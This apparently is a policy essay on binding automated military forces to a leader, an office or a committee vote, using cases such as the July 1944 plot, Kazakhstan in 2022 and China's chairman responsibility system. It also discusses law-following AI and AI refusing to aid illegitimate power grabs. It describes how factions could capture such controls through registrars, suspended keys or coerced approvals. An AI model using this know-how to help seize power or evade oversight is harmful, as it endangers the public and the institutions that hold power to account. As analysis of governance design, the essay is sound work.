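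The leader could also try to keep ruling after death, through stored instructions or a model trained to carry out his wishes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* observes that constitutions and scriptures help institutions last for centuries because people can copy them unchanged, and that AI could let a regime copy itself in a similar way. But people still interpret constitutions and scriptures, and they could also influence how a model applies a dead leader's wishes. If the model had to choose between two ministers he had praised in different years, each minister would try to control what evidence it received. Written instructions are harder to manipulate in this way, but they may not cover events he never imagined.

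The same work describes how advanced AI might let people make irrevocable commitments, such as a promise to retaliate that holds even when retaliation hurts them. A ruler could use this against his colleagues by announcing that if he dies violently, the force will arrest the entire committee. The threat could deter a plot if the committee believed it. It would be disastrous if the system mistook an accident for murder, because the only person authorized to call off the arrests would be dead.

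### The oath to Hitler and the plot of 20 July 1944

The German armed forces replaced their oath to the constitution with an oath to one man in two steps. Under the Weimar Republic, soldiers swore loyalty to the constitution and promised to obey "the President and my superiors", as quoted by the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum (USHMM). After Hitler became chancellor in 1933, they swore loyalty to people and country instead. President Paul von Hindenburg died on 2 August 1934, and the same day they swore "unconditional obedience" to Adolf Hitler by name. USHMM's *German Military Oaths* says that the senior generals drew up this oath themselves, partly to win Hitler's favour, and that he was surprised enough to write a letter of thanks.

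The soldiers' oath to Hitler was not an access rule, and they could break it, but it worked like a personal binding that ends at death. *Coup by Teleprinter* (Jander 2019) argues that Hitler's death would have released soldiers from the oath and brought several discontented but undecided generals into the plot. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum is more sceptical about how much the oath itself held officers back, noting that some would-be resisters cited it sincerely and others because it was convenient.

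The plotters worked mainly from the headquarters of the Reserve Army in Berlin. They took over Valkyrie, an official contingency plan for putting down unrest at home. In their first teleprinter message, they announced "The Führer Adolf Hitler is dead", accused a clique of party leaders of trying to seize power, and transferred executive authority to the armed forces. They sent it under the name of Field Marshal Erwin von Witzleben, whom the regime had moved to the reserve list. In access-control terms, they relied on a claim of death, an existing plan and the name of a man with no current command.

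Colonel Claus von Stauffenberg's bomb went off at Hitler's headquarters in East Prussia at 12.42 p.m. on 20 July and killed four people, but not Hitler. The plotters waited until the afternoon to send out their orders because, according to Heinemann (2020) in *Das Ende des Staatsstreichs*, they could not risk repeating what had happened on 15 July. That day they had issued the alert before the planned attack, Stauffenberg had not set off his bomb, and they had barely managed to pass the alert off as an exercise. On 20 July most district headquarters also needed time to decrypt the messages, and the announcement of Hitler's death reached them together with radio reports that he had survived.

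Most commanders held back from carrying out the plotters' orders. In Stuttgart, the district staff ignored them and finished work at six as usual, according to the Landesbildungsserver Baden-Württemberg, a state education website. In Paris, the army disarmed and jailed the SS and police. According to the German Resistance Memorial Center's *The Attempted Coup of July 20, 1944*, units in Vienna, Prague and Kassel carried out some of the orders before the situation turned against the plotters that evening.

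The decisive exchange in Berlin was a telephone call between Hitler and Major Otto Ernst Remer, who commanded the guard battalion there. *Aus den Akten des 20. Juli* (Aus Politik und Zeitgeschichte, 1954) prints the report Remer wrote two days later. The city commandant, General Paul von Hase, told Remer that Hitler had met with an accident and that the army now held executive power. Hase ordered him to seal off the government quarter and let nobody through, including generals and ministers. Remer's men had done so by 6.30 p.m. Remer then went to see the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, against Hase's express order. Goebbels put him on the telephone to Hitler, who asked whether Remer recognised his voice. Remer said yes, and Hitler placed him under his own direct command. This allowed Remer to refuse a general's summons and have soldiers escort the general to him.

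Remer had good reason to make himself look good in his account, since he had spent part of the afternoon carrying out the plotters' orders and the regime was hunting for accomplices. He says he found it odd that nobody had named a successor, but he could not remember when he first said so. Heinemann gives Remer's subordinates more of the credit for the early suspicion, but agrees that the call came at about seven o'clock and won Remer over.

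Hitler's personal authority did not reach everyone at once. When Remer's adjutant approached a tank unit that evening, a colonel had just told its commander that the tanks answered only to General Heinz Guderian and that anyone who disobeyed would be shot. Another officer had to drive over to find out which side the unit was on. General Friedrich Fromm, who commanded the Reserve Army, had refused to join the plot. Hitler had already replaced him with Heinrich Himmler and forbidden anyone to carry out Fromm's orders, but around midnight guard soldiers still obeyed Fromm's order to shoot Stauffenberg and three others.

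If the guard battalion had been machines that obeyed only Hitler's key, Hase's order would have failed, unless Hitler had signed an emergency plan that the commandant could activate. With such a plan, the machines would have sealed the ministries as Remer's men did, and no suspicious lieutenant would have gone to ask Goebbels what was happening. A voice on the telephone would be poor proof of identity today, since an aide could fake it. A digital signature would be better, but if Hitler's signing device had been in the room with the bomb, he might have survived with no way to prove who he was.

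Armed units changed sides during the plot when their belief about whether Hitler was alive changed. Heinemann considers his survival the most important of many reasons for the plot's collapse, so we can't tell from this episode how much the oath mattered by itself.

### Nazarbayev's lifelong chairmanship

A leader can also give up office and keep a personal right to command. Nursultan Nazarbayev did this after leading Kazakhstan for nearly three decades. The Astana Times' *Kazakh President given right to head National Security Council for life* reported on a law, in force from July 2018, that let him chair the country's Security Council for life because of his "historic mission". The law also made the council's decisions binding on other state bodies. Nazarbayev resigned as president in March 2019 but remained chairman of the council and of the ruling party, Nur Otan.

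Kazakhstan was a dominant-party state, so it only partly matches the single-party case. Other parties sat in parliament, but the Jamestown Foundation's *Kazakhstan’s President Tokayev Struggles to Break With Nazarbayev Era* describes them as invariably backing Nur Otan on major initiatives.

The new president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, was also commander-in-chief, so both he and Nazarbayev had a claim on the security services. In a 2024 interview excerpted in Orda.kz's *Elections, Qantar, Nazarbayev*, Tokayev recalled officials arguing that Nazarbayev's status as Elbasy, or Leader of the Nation, ranked above the presidency. Turan's *Kazakhstan's president accused Nazarbayev of political indelicacy and attempts to regain power* reports Tokayev's complaint that Nazarbayev kept holding meetings with ministers, and a joke that he had been promoted to the president's office after resigning. Tokayev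 won the quarrel and this is his account of it, but the law did give the two men overlapping authority.

In January 2022, protests over fuel prices in Kazakhstan turned violent. Chatham House's *Tokayev faces double challenge in a troubled Kazakhstan* (2022) describes both legitimate protest and an attempted palace coup. On 5 January, President Tokayev announced on television that he was taking over the Security Council immediately, Reuters reported in *Kazakh leader removes veteran ex-president from key security post* (2022). The law still gave the chair to his predecessor, Nazarbayev. On 19 January, the lower house voted to revoke Nazarbayev's right to chair the council, according to OSW (2022), a Warsaw research institute. TRT World's *Kazakh President Tokayev strips predecessor Nazarbayev of key powers* (2022) reports that Tokayev signed the change on 7 February.

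By then Tokayev had won. He had dismissed the head of the security service, Karim Massimov, whom the authorities then arrested, and Nazarbayev's nephew Samat Abish had lost his post as Massimov's deputy. According to a statement from Akorda, the presidential office, the acting interior and defence ministers and the security chief reported to Tokayev as troops from a Russian-led alliance arrived to protect strategic sites. According to official figures, 227 people died.

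The ministers and commanders who followed Tokayev accepted a televised announcement even though it conflicted with a law that had not been repealed. Machines that held only Nazarbayev's key would not have accepted it. Tokayev would have needed Nazarbayev's cooperation, his device, or the help of someone who could change the enrolment record, and parliament's vote would not have affected the machines until someone changed that record. Tokayev put much of the blame on Nazarbayev's closest associates, who he said had exploited the divided authority for their own ends. If he was right, an automated force would have given those associates a stronger weapon, because whoever could get Nazarbayev, then 81, to sign would have controlled the machines. But requiring Nazarbayev's key would also have stopped Tokayev if his own move was the real seizure of power.

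The new law avoided a repeat by removing the name and giving the chairmanship to the president, "based on position and not on an individual", Current Time reported.

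## Systems that obey whoever holds an office

Kazakhstan switched from a personal binding to an office binding when it replaced Nazarbayev's name in the law with the office of president. An automated force can make the same switch if its machines use a register of office-holders to look up who holds a title, such as chairman of the military commission.

A register entry would contain the title, the holder's name and public key, and the start and end dates of the term. An official called the registrar signs the entry. When an order arrives, a gate controller finds the current entry, checks the registrar's signature on it, and uses the key in the entry to check the order. The chairman can also attach the signed entry to each order as an appointment certificate, which machines can check without a connection until it expires.

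Under this rule, control of the system passes to the next person who holds the office. If colleagues vote a chairman out, he also loses control of the system, provided that someone updates the register of office-holders.

### The vacant post

In the hypothetical succession, the register lists the dead leader as chairman until somebody records his death, so his aides have the same few hours to act as they would under personal binding. The six surviving committee members then have to get a new name into the register. China's rules show how much discretion such a procedure can leave.

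Asia Society's *Xi Jinping's Succession Dilemma*, written in early 2024, points out that under the party charter, no one clearly has the right to start choosing a successor if the general secretary dies. The Central Committee elects the general secretary at a full meeting, or plenum, but the Politburo convenes the plenum and the general secretary convenes the Politburo. The essay suggests that Cai Qi, a standing committee member who then ran both the Central Secretariat and the General Office, could get the Politburo convened anyway. The charter makes the Secretariat the Politburo's working body, so Cai could argue that it may call the Politburo together. His General Office also had the authority to interpret the regulations on Central Committee meetings, and he would probably have been the first senior leader to hear of any change in Xi's health.

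By Asia Society's count, it would take only 13 Politburo members to hold a valid meeting and convene a plenum, 103 Central Committee members to hold the plenum, and 52 of those 103 to elect a general secretary. The essay treats these numbers as a theoretical minimum, since a real contender would also need the support of the propaganda system, the army and the security services, and would want the vote to look unanimous.

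These figures change whenever the party expels members. Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026) reports that 162 full members attended the plenum of October 2026, so 82 votes would have been a majority of those present. Caixin's *五中全会人事调整一览 张升民上将增选为中央政治局委员* (2026) reports that the party expelled 24 full members and nine alternates, and promoted ten alternates to full membership. The Politburo can also act against a member before the plenum meets. It expelled the general Zhang Youxia on 21 September, subject to the plenum's confirmation, according to Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026). In a contested succession, a faction with a Politburo majority could expel its opponents in the same way, then seek approval from a plenum more favourable to it.

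An automated force makes this worse because it runs the checkpoints that members pass on their way to the meeting. Whoever commands it before the meeting could turn back twenty members and so choose the majority that will appoint the next commander.

The survivors may also disagree about who is in charge until the meeting. Under Article 84 of China's state constitution, the vice-president becomes president if the post falls vacant. The Asia Society essay calls the presidency easily the least important of Xi's three main posts, because the president acts on decisions of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, or its standing committee. But it imagines a vice-president who became president this way working with the head of that committee to influence the succession through appointments or emergency decrees.

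The constitution has no such clause for the chairman of the military commission. In China Daily's English text, the full Congress elects the chairman. Between the Congress's annual sessions, its standing committee can fill the commission's other seats, but only on the chairman's nomination, so if the chairman dies, it can't fill them until the Congress elects a successor. The standing committee or a fifth of the deputies could call an extra session, but bringing nearly 3,000 people to Beijing takes time.

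Designers could close the gap in software by letting the vice-chairman command the force for, say, 72 hours. They would then have to define a vacancy, which is easy for death but harder for a coma or a chairman who has not answered messages for a day. The clause would also bring back a version of the crown-prince problem, because the vice-chairman would gain three days of command from the chairman's death. Limiting his powers to keeping existing orders in force would weaken that incentive, though an existing order to keep the compound closed might be enough for him to secure power.

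Finally, somebody has to certify the result. Suppose the six survivors split into two groups of three, and each group meets, elects a chairman and sends its minutes to the registrar. The machines will obey whichever chairman the registrar certifies, so a middle-ranking official with no vote in either meeting can give one side an army. A delay can have the same effect, whether he falls ill, loses his smart card or insists on better paperwork. A state could require a second official to countersign, which would make bribery harder, but either official could then hold up the certification.

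### Which office should command?

The designers first have to decide which office the machines should obey. In China there are at least three candidates: the party leader, the state president and the chairman of the military commission. Different people have held these posts at the same time. China also has two military commissions, which normally have the same members, but the Central Committee appoints the party's commission and the National People's Congress appoints the state's.

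| Date | Party leader | State president | Chairman of the party's commission | Chairman of the state's commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1988 | Zhao Ziyang | Yang Shangkun | Deng Xiaoping | Deng Xiaoping |
| December 2002 | Hu Jintao | Jiang Zemin | Jiang Zemin | Jiang Zemin |
| December 2003 | Hu Jintao | Hu Jintao | Jiang Zemin | Jiang Zemin |
| December 2004 | Hu Jintao | Hu Jintao | Hu Jintao | Jiang Zemin |
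| December 2026 | Xi Jinping | Xi Jinping | Xi Jinping | Xi Jinping |

Snape, who studies Chinese politics at the University of Glasgow, explains in *PLA Tremors and the Chairman in Charge* that the split was legal because the party changed its charter in 1987 so that the chairman of its Central Military Commission no longer had to sit on the standing committee. This allowed Deng to remain chairman, and he still held the post when the army enforced martial law in Beijing in 1989. The same rule allowed Jiang to stay on as chairman of the commission until September 2004, although Hu had become party leader in November 2002 and Jiang was no longer even a member of the Central Committee. Snape calculates that different people led the party and the army for more than a third of the three decades before Xi took over.

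An automated force bound to the leader of China's Communist Party would have switched from Jiang Zemin to Hu Jintao in 2002. A force bound to the chair of the party's military commission would have switched in 2004, and one bound to the chair of the state's military commission in March 2005. All three choices fit the principle that the party commands the army, so designers could not have used that principle to choose among them.

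The party routinely names its commission at a congress four to six months before the legislature approves the state version. Snape asks what would happen if the two chairmen disagreed in a crisis during those months, and whether support might gather around the state's chairman. Machines would follow whichever commission's list their designers had connected, whereas human officers could guess which chairman would win.

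Office binding would also have denied some powerful people control of the machines. Deng gave up his last chairmanship in 1990, yet in 1992 he toured southern China and forced Jiang to return to economic reform. Many officers would probably still have listened to him, but a register of office-holders would not have included his name. Other former leaders keep their influence through people who hold office. The Jamestown Foundation's *Party Congress Reshuffle Strengthens Xi’s Hold on Central Military Commission* describes how Hu still influenced the commission after his retirement through two vice-chairmen he had appointed in 2012. Office-bound machines would have accepted any order within those vice-chairmen's delegated powers, even one that Hu had suggested.

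### The chairman responsibility system

Xi has tried to close these gaps with the *chairman responsibility system*. It makes the chairman of the military commission responsible for all of its work, and gives him command of the armed forces and the final decision on every major military question. China's state constitution has included the principle since 1982, but only for the state's commission. The party added it to its own charter in 2017.

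Much of the detail is in the commission's unpublished work rules, which Snape pieces together from official journals and press briefings. The chairman must approve troop operations and the appointment of senior officers, and must sign every document issued in the commission's name. He approves its meetings and their agendas. Vice-chairmen only assist him, and need his permission to leave Beijing to inspect troops. Lower units must ask for instructions on important matters and report back on what they did, which gives the chairman better information but can produce a backlog of requests. Party doctrine now holds that the general secretary should also be the chairman, which rules out another arrangement like Jiang's.

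A programmer could turn much of this into an authorization rule that accepts major orders only with the chairman's signature, rejects orders from a vice-chairman acting alone, and logs the outcome. But in practice, Mulvenon recalls in *The Cult of Xi and the Rise of the CMC Chairman*, the generals below the chairman ran so much themselves under Jiang and Hu that people spoke mockingly of a "vice-chairman responsibility system".

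On 24 January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations into Zhang Youxia, the senior vice-chairman, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff. An editorial in the army's newspaper accused them of having "seriously trampled upon and undermined" the chairman responsibility system (translated in Bishop, *PLA purges intensify*, 2026). According to MP-IDSA's *Xi Jinping, the Chinese Military and the Struggle for Power*, the same newspaper wrote in 2016 that two earlier vice-chairmen, Guo Boxiong and Xu Caihou, had seriously undermined the system.

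Tang (2026), in *Zhang Youxia’s Differences with Xi Jinping Led to His Purge*, thinks the new wording was deliberate. When the party purged He Weidong, another vice-chairman, in October 2025, the newspaper accused him of undermining the system but not of trampling on it. Tang takes the stronger verb to mean that Zhang and Liu defied Xi openly, probably over how fast the army should train for joint operations. He adds that both men had praised the system in earlier years but did not mention it by name in speeches in March 2025.

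This is ingenious, but it rests on a verb and a missing phrase. The passage Bishop translates names no order that Zhang refused or issued without permission. Xinhua's English report on the two men's expulsion in September lists cliques, disloyalty and bribes, but does not mention the chairman responsibility system. Snape declines to judge whether they trampled on it, and points out that the party applies its rules selectively and sometimes retrospectively. The charge shows that the leadership considers bypassing the chairman a grave offence, but outsiders can't tell whether Zhang bypassed him.

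### Does the system bind the army to an office or to Xi?

On paper, the chairman responsibility system of China's Central Military Commission (CMC) binds the army to an office. The 1982 constitution's wording has applied to four chairmen in turn, and Xi's name is not in the system's title. Even the English version of the charge against Zhang in China Daily (2026) refers to "ultimate responsibility resting with the CMC chairman".

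The army's instructions to its own members put more emphasis on Xi himself. Mulvenon quotes a commission document of November 2017 that tells the armed forces to follow the command of Chairman Xi and enable him "to feel assured". The Diplomat (2017) noted that guidelines issued that month stressed loyalty to Xi as an individual and did not mention the Central Committee. ISDP's *When Loyalty Becomes Liability* likewise calls the system the mechanism through which Xi exercises personal command, and the Institute for the Study of War's *Xi Jinping’s Military Purges Leave Him Increasingly Powerful but Isolated* (2026) equates it with his ultimate authority over the commission and the army.

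While Xi is chairman, an order to obey the chairman and an order to obey Xi have the same effect, so events to date don't show which reading is correct. The two orders would have different effects if he retired and kept giving orders, as Deng did, or if someone else became chairman while he was alive. Mulvenon suspected in 2017 that the system might help Xi avoid that situation by giving him a reason to stay in command past the usual age and term limits.

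The chairman has not always had the control in practice that the rule gives him. Hu held the office from 2004, but the vice-chairmen kept considerable autonomy, which some scholars attribute to their loyalty to Jiang, who had promoted them. Saunders (2026) finds in *PLA Autonomy and the Chinese Military Purges* that Xi claimed the right to make all military decisions but still respected many of the army's institutional interests. Machines that checked for the chairman's signature would have made a weak chairman like Hu much stronger, because no general could have quietly ignored him. Automation could therefore increase the formal office's power in practice without any change to the party charter.

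Zhang's case also shows how slowly a register can change. A source told the South China Morning Post, which Bishop cites, that investigators detained him several days before the January announcement. AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026) reported that the legislature's standing committee removed him from the state's military commission only on 28 August. ABC News reported that the plenum in October confirmed the party's personnel changes. For seven months, Zhang was in detention but still formally vice-chairman of the state's commission, so a force that checked only the state commission's list would have accepted an order signed with his key.

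In practice, somebody would have suspended the key in January. But a power to suspend an office-holder's credentials without removing him from office can also be used against a chairman, and a plotter would find it much easier to use than a vote of the Central Committee.

### Khrushchev's removal in 1964

In June 1957 a majority of the Soviet Presidium tried to remove Khrushchev, who insisted that only the Central Committee, which had elected him, could dismiss him. Military aircraft flew Central Committee members to Moscow, and the committee kept him in office. In an interview with Kuo, in *Elite Power Struggles After Stalin and Mao*, Torigian gives most of the credit to Marshal Zhukov, who controlled the armed forces and confronted Khrushchev's opponents with evidence of their part in Stalin's crimes. If an automated force had obeyed whoever a register listed as leader, and the Presidium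 had controlled that register, Khrushchev's enemies might have gained command of the force that week. He would have kept command throughout if the Central Committee had controlled the register.

In October 1964 the party bodies and the security services were on the same side, against Khrushchev. He was on holiday by the Black Sea when Leonid Brezhnev and other colleagues called him back for a Presidium meeting. The head of the KGB, Vladimir Semichastny, had joined the plot. He changed the guards at Khrushchev's homes and met him at the airport on 13 October. The Presidium spent that day and part of the next attacking Khrushchev's record until he agreed to go. On the evening of 14 October the Central Committee accepted his resignation, officially on grounds of age and health, and elected Brezhnev in his place.

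We can't tell from this episode whether the vote or the guards mattered more, because both favoured the same side. The body with the right to appoint a leader did so and armed men accepted the result, which looks like office binding at its best, but the guards had changed sides before the vote. Torigian also tells Kuo that Khrushchev lost only narrowly, to people who felt they had to act before he purged them.

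Khrushchev was still party leader when he landed in Moscow and for more than a day afterwards. Machines strictly bound to his office would have obeyed him until the Central Committee voted. Those at the airport and outside the meeting room would have taken orders from him rather than from Semichastny, the KGB chief, unless Khrushchev had already given Semichastny authority over them. The plotters would have had to keep Khrushchev away from his signing device, or follow the procedure first and confront him afterwards, by holding the plenum before he left the coast. Office binding would also have given Khrushchev, if he had heard about the plot in time, a force to arrest the people who were about to vote.

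### Noon on 20 January

The United States transfers command of its nuclear weapons from one president to the next on a fixed timetable. A military aide follows the president with a briefcase, known as the "football", which holds attack options and communications equipment. The president carries a card of codes, known as the "biscuit", to prove their identity to the Pentagon. Under the Twentieth Amendment, a president's term ends at noon on 20 January. By then the successor has received a briefing and a card, and at noon the new codes replace the old ones.

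The arrangement worked in 2021 even though the outgoing president, Donald Trump, disputed the election result and did not attend his successor's inauguration. Trump flew to Florida that morning with an aide carrying one football, while a second aide waited at the Capitol with another for Joe Biden. The military could cancel Trump's card and activate Biden's without either man's help.

Several things made this possible that the hypothetical committee lacks. Everyone knew the date decades ahead. Congress had certified the winner two weeks before, in a process the outgoing president did not control. The new credential existed before the old one expired. If a president dies, the vice-president takes over at once, without a meeting. People carry out each step, so the comparison with machines is an analogy. The card establishes only that the caller is the person the military recognises as president.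 If two people had both claimed the office at noon, the officers at the Pentagon would have had to decide whose card to honour.

A ruling party could copy part of this. Party congresses normally meet every five years, and in November 2012 Xi took over both the party leadership and the chairmanship of the party's military commission from Hu in the same week. A registrar could have prepared Xi's entry in advance with a starting time. Such a timetable helps with a planned retirement, but not when a leader who has refused to name an heir dies unexpectedly between congresses.

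### An AI that judges who lawfully holds office

A trained model given the party's rules and minutes might detect an unlawful appointment, which a register lookup can't do. For example, it could find that only eleven Politburo members attended when the rules required thirteen, or that two of the people listed as voting were in detention at the time.

But two versions of a model can interpret the same charter differently, as two competent lawyers can. If every machine runs the same version, they will probably all make the same mistake. Human guards might disagree about a doubtful appointment, which would slow everyone down, whereas a thousand copies of a model could accept the wrong person within a second. Designers could again allow the model only to delay, here by holding up a new register entry for a limited time, but a faction that wanted delay would then have a strong reason to supply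 it with objections.

The most complete proposal for machines that put law above obedience is *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025). It argues that AI agents in high-stakes settings, especially government, should be loyal to the people they serve only within the law, and should refuse orders that break core parts of constitutional or criminal law. The paper warns against an "AI henchman" that commits crimes for its principal as readily as it does routine tasks. Older schemes required programmers to translate statutes into code, but the paper notes that current models can already read and reason about laws in ordinary language. It also proposes that legislators place legal duties directly on AI agents, which would not require giving them rights.

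A law-following guard in the hypothetical compound would treat a disputed succession as a legal question. It would check whether the person giving the order held the office lawfully and, separately, whether the order itself was lawful. The second check could matter even when the first had no answer. Article 37 of China's constitution, for example, forbids any arrest without the approval or decision of a prosecutor's office or a court. A guard that applied it literally would not detain five committee members on a chairman's word alone, whoever the chairman was. It would also obstruct the party's own investigators, who routinely detain officials without a prosecutor's approval, so the party would be unlikely to tolerate it for long.

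Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses a broader standard than legality. In its published constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should think and behave, Anthropic asks Claude to refuse to help people seize or entrench power illegitimately. Like Roff and Forethought's researchers, Anthropic worries that AI could replace people who might refuse to take part. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether people are gaining power through a process widely recognised as fair, or through fraud, coercion and evasion of legal limits. It should also consider whether courts, elections, a free press or other institutions can hold that power to account, and whether the action is open or depends on concealment. The January 2026 version covers Anthropic's general-access models but not some that it trains for specialised uses, so it is not a specification for an armed force.

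These tests distinguish an election from a coup fairly well, but they are much less useful for choosing between two factions of a ruling party. No faction can offer a contested election, an independent court or a free press, and the decisive meetings are held in private. A model that applied the tests strictly would reject both sides. It would also have rejected Brezhnev in 1964 and Hu in 2002, whose accessions were orderly by their parties' standards. If its designers required only compliance with the party's own rules, they would again have to decide what those rules mean.

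In a one-party state, a contender may be able to change who legally holds an office. China's constitution gives the legislature's standing committee the power to interpret both the constitution and the laws. A faction that controlled the committee could issue an interpretation confirming that its candidate was acting chairman, and a law-following machine would have a good legal reason to obey him. The party can change the meaning of its internal rules just as easily. Snape notes that it condemned Guo and Xu for running the commission in a way that may have counted as legitimate at the time. A model trained on the earlier practice would have learned to accept their orders.

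Designers could freeze the charter and its accepted interpretation on a certain date and have the system ignore anything issued after the leader's death. That would stop a reinterpretation issued at dawn, but it would also block a lawful amendment that all six survivors supported. It would not have helped with the first problem of the night in China, because the 2024 charter did not specify who convenes the Politburo when the general secretary is dead.

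## Systems that need approval from several members of a ruling body

With office binding, the machines can't accept a new commander until somebody establishes who lawfully holds the post. Collective binding can work while the post is vacant, because the machines check only whether enough members of a body have approved an order. In the hypothetical compound, the six survivors could command the force on the first night without electing anyone, if enough of them agreed.

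Forethought proposes dividing control of autonomous weapons so that no single person has enough of them to stage a coup. One version splits the force among many officers, so that a general can command large numbers of machines only through human subordinates. In another, a large force acts as a unit, but several people must approve its orders before they take effect. Bigger changes in strategic objectives could require more approvals, and a court could veto unlawful orders.

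A court veto would add little where the ruling party appoints the judges. The sliding scale of approvals would be easier to copy. A committee might require two approvals to close the compound's gates for an hour, four to detain an official and six to detain one of its own members. Somebody would have to classify each order, and factions would exploit the boundaries between categories. For example, four members who lacked the six votes to detain a colleague might instead order the machines to lock the building he was in.

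### Counting votes in a committee of seven

If k of n members must approve an order, the smallest group that can block it has n − k + 1 members. The table applies this to a committee of seven and shows what happens when three seats are empty.

| Rule | Approvals needed | Members needed to block | With three seats empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four of seven | 4 | 4 | All four survivors must approve |
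| Five of seven | 5 | 3 | No order can pass |
| Unanimity | 7 | 1 | No order can pass |
| Majority of sitting members | 4 | 4 | Three of the four survivors must approve |

In a seven-member body with all seats filled, the number of approvals needed and the number of members needed to block always add up to eight. Raising the threshold therefore means that a plotter must win over or coerce more people to command the force, but fewer to paralyse it. Designers can't lower the threshold very far, because under a three-of-seven rule two separate groups of three could send contradictory but valid orders.

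If one member of a seven-person committee dies and orders still need four approvals, three of the six survivors can block an order, where it previously took four members. An even split therefore leaves the committee unable to act.

A fixed threshold is easier to build than one based on a majority of sitting members. For a committee of seven, the machines can require four approvals regardless of who is still in office. A threshold based on sitting members requires a register of who they are, and each expulsion can lower the number of approvals needed. A faction of three would gain a majority if the committee shrank from seven to five, so it would have good reason to get two of its opponents declared dead, expelled or unfit to serve.

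Many ruling parties would want the leader's vote to count for more. A seven-member body might, for example, require four approvals, including the chairman's. In 1954, Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik published a way to measure each member's power under such a rule. If the members approve an order one after another, the decisive member is the one whose approval completes the requirement. A member's *Shapley–Shubik index* is the share of all possible sequences in which that member is decisive.

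The chairman is decisive if he comes fourth, fifth, sixth or seventh, because at least three colleagues have approved by then and only his approval is missing. His index is therefore 4/7. The six colleagues split the remaining 3/7 equally, so each has 1/14. Without the veto, every member would have 1/7. By this measure the veto makes the chairman eight times as powerful as a colleague, although he can't order anything without three of them.

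If a chairman with a veto died, the six surviving members could not command the machines, even unanimously, until somebody registered a new chairman. The committee would then face all the problems of binding the machines to an office, just when it most needed to avoid them.

### Why allies purge one another

A majority is worth less to its members if they can't trust one another afterwards. Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modeled this problem in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008). In their model, each member of a ruling group has some power, such as troops or followers. Any subgroup with more than half of the total power can expel everyone else, who then lose their power for good. Members want above all to stay in the ruling group, and then to share it with as few others as possible. Nobody can make a binding promise not to expel an ally later.

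Before joining a purge, then, a member has to work out whether he would survive the next one. When members have nearly equal power, the answer depends on how many there are:

- With two members, the slightly stronger one has more than half of the power and expels the other.
- With three, any two could expel the third. But the weaker of the two would be next, so he refuses, and all three stay.
- With four or five, three members have a majority and know that they will be safe together, so they expel the rest.
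- With six, the three strongest have slightly more than half of the power, and do the same.
- With seven, three members are no longer enough. A group of four, five or six could win, but it would then shrink to three, and those who would lose their places refuse to join.

The stable sizes are therefore 1, 3 and 7, and the next is 15. Each is one more than twice the size before it.

In the hypothetical succession, the leader's death therefore puts his colleagues in danger from one another, even if none of them liked him. Seven nearly equal members are safe from one another, but six are not, and three of the six can expect to lose their places.

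Real committees rarely meet the model's conditions. A ruler with more than half of the power can expel everyone else, and in most single-party states the leader is far stronger than any colleague. The model also assumes that members know how much power each of them has, but in 1953 Beria's colleagues could not be sure what the armed men around them would do. It also ignores members' usefulness to one another, although a ruler who expels all his generals still needs somebody to run the army. The model's reasoning, that members spare a colleague because they fear they might be next, matters more than the exact sizes it gives.

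### Would machine-counted votes make promises credible?

If an automated force will arrest committee members, it may not supply the commitment that these politicians lack. It would apply the same threshold after a purge as before it, and no general could persuade it to make an exception, but reworking the model with the force's rules gives a less reassuring result.

If a seven-member body has a fixed threshold of four approvals, four members can order the machines to arrest the other three. After that, all four must approve every order, so no three of them can have the fourth arrested. The four can foresee this, so they lose the fear of being purged next, which had held the seven members together. Machines that reliably enforce the threshold therefore make a purge safer to start, because they protect the members who carry it out from each other.

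Requiring a majority of sitting members has a similar effect when all votes are exactly equal. In the original model, a pair is unstable because one member is always slightly stronger. If each has one vote, the pair is stable because neither has a majority. Two members of a committee of three can therefore expel the third without either risking expulsion by the other. By the same reasoning, the stable sizes become 1, 2, 4 and 8.

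| What a purge requires | Stable sizes | Seven members shrink to | Six members shrink to |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half of nearly equal power | 1, 3, 7 | No change | 3 |
| A majority of sitting members, with equal votes | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Four approvals, whatever the number of members | 4 or fewer | 4 | 4 |

These results assume that empty seats stay empty and that members care only about keeping power and sharing it with few others. Acemoglu and colleagues found a related effect among human coalitions, where making purges harder does not always make the ruling group larger. For example, if a purge needs more than two-thirds of the group's power, two nearly equal members are safe together because neither has that much. The two strongest members of a group of three can therefore expel the weakest without then being able to purge each other.

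A stronger commitment would require unanimity for any order against a member. This would prevent members from using the machines to arrest a colleague, even one who was organising a coup. A member's opponents might still take him off the list of members first and then have the machines arrest him as an ordinary citizen, so the protection would depend on the procedure for removing members.

The approval requirement would also bind only the machines. If four members had human bodyguards or a loyal prosecutor, they could have a colleague arrested without using the automated force. To protect him, the force would need standing instructions to resist unauthorised arrests, and whoever wrote those instructions would have to decide which arrests were authorised.

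### Six survivors and four approvals

Suppose the force in the compound needs four of seven approvals, and still needs four after the leader dies. Three of the surviving members want the premier to succeed him, two want the security minister, and one is undecided.

In a six-member body where four members must approve, the premier's group has three votes, the security minister's group has two, and one member is undecided. The premier's group needs one more vote. The security minister's group can't reach four even with the undecided member, but those three members can together block any proposal. If each group votes as a bloc, the Shapley–Shubik index gives the premier's group 2/3 of the power, and the security minister's group and the undecided member 1/6 each. The undecided member has as much bargaining power as the security minister's group because either can complete the premier's majority.

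He might ask for the defence ministry in return for his vote. If the four then arrest the security minister's supporters, the fixed threshold makes this bargain fairly safe for him, because the other three will still need his approval for every later order. If the machines required only a majority of sitting members, the other three could turn on him as soon as the arrests were over. They might hold back, knowing that two of them could then remove the third, but he would have to rely on their caution because his vote could not block them.

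Even four members who agree may find it difficult to act. The first to approve an arrest has put his name to a plot, and if nobody follows, the intended victim may find out. Beria's colleagues faced this risk in 1953. Designers could reduce it by keeping approvals sealed until the fourth arrived and deleting them if it never did. Frightened members could then find out whether they had a majority. But sealed approvals would help four ambitious members remove three innocent ones as much as they would help a committee remove a tyrant, and a technician who could read them early would know of every plot.

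Members might also use force to get approvals. The premier's group already has three, so it needs to use force against only one other member. It could hold him in his office until he approved, or take his device and learn the PIN from his secretary. In either case, the machines would receive four valid approvals.

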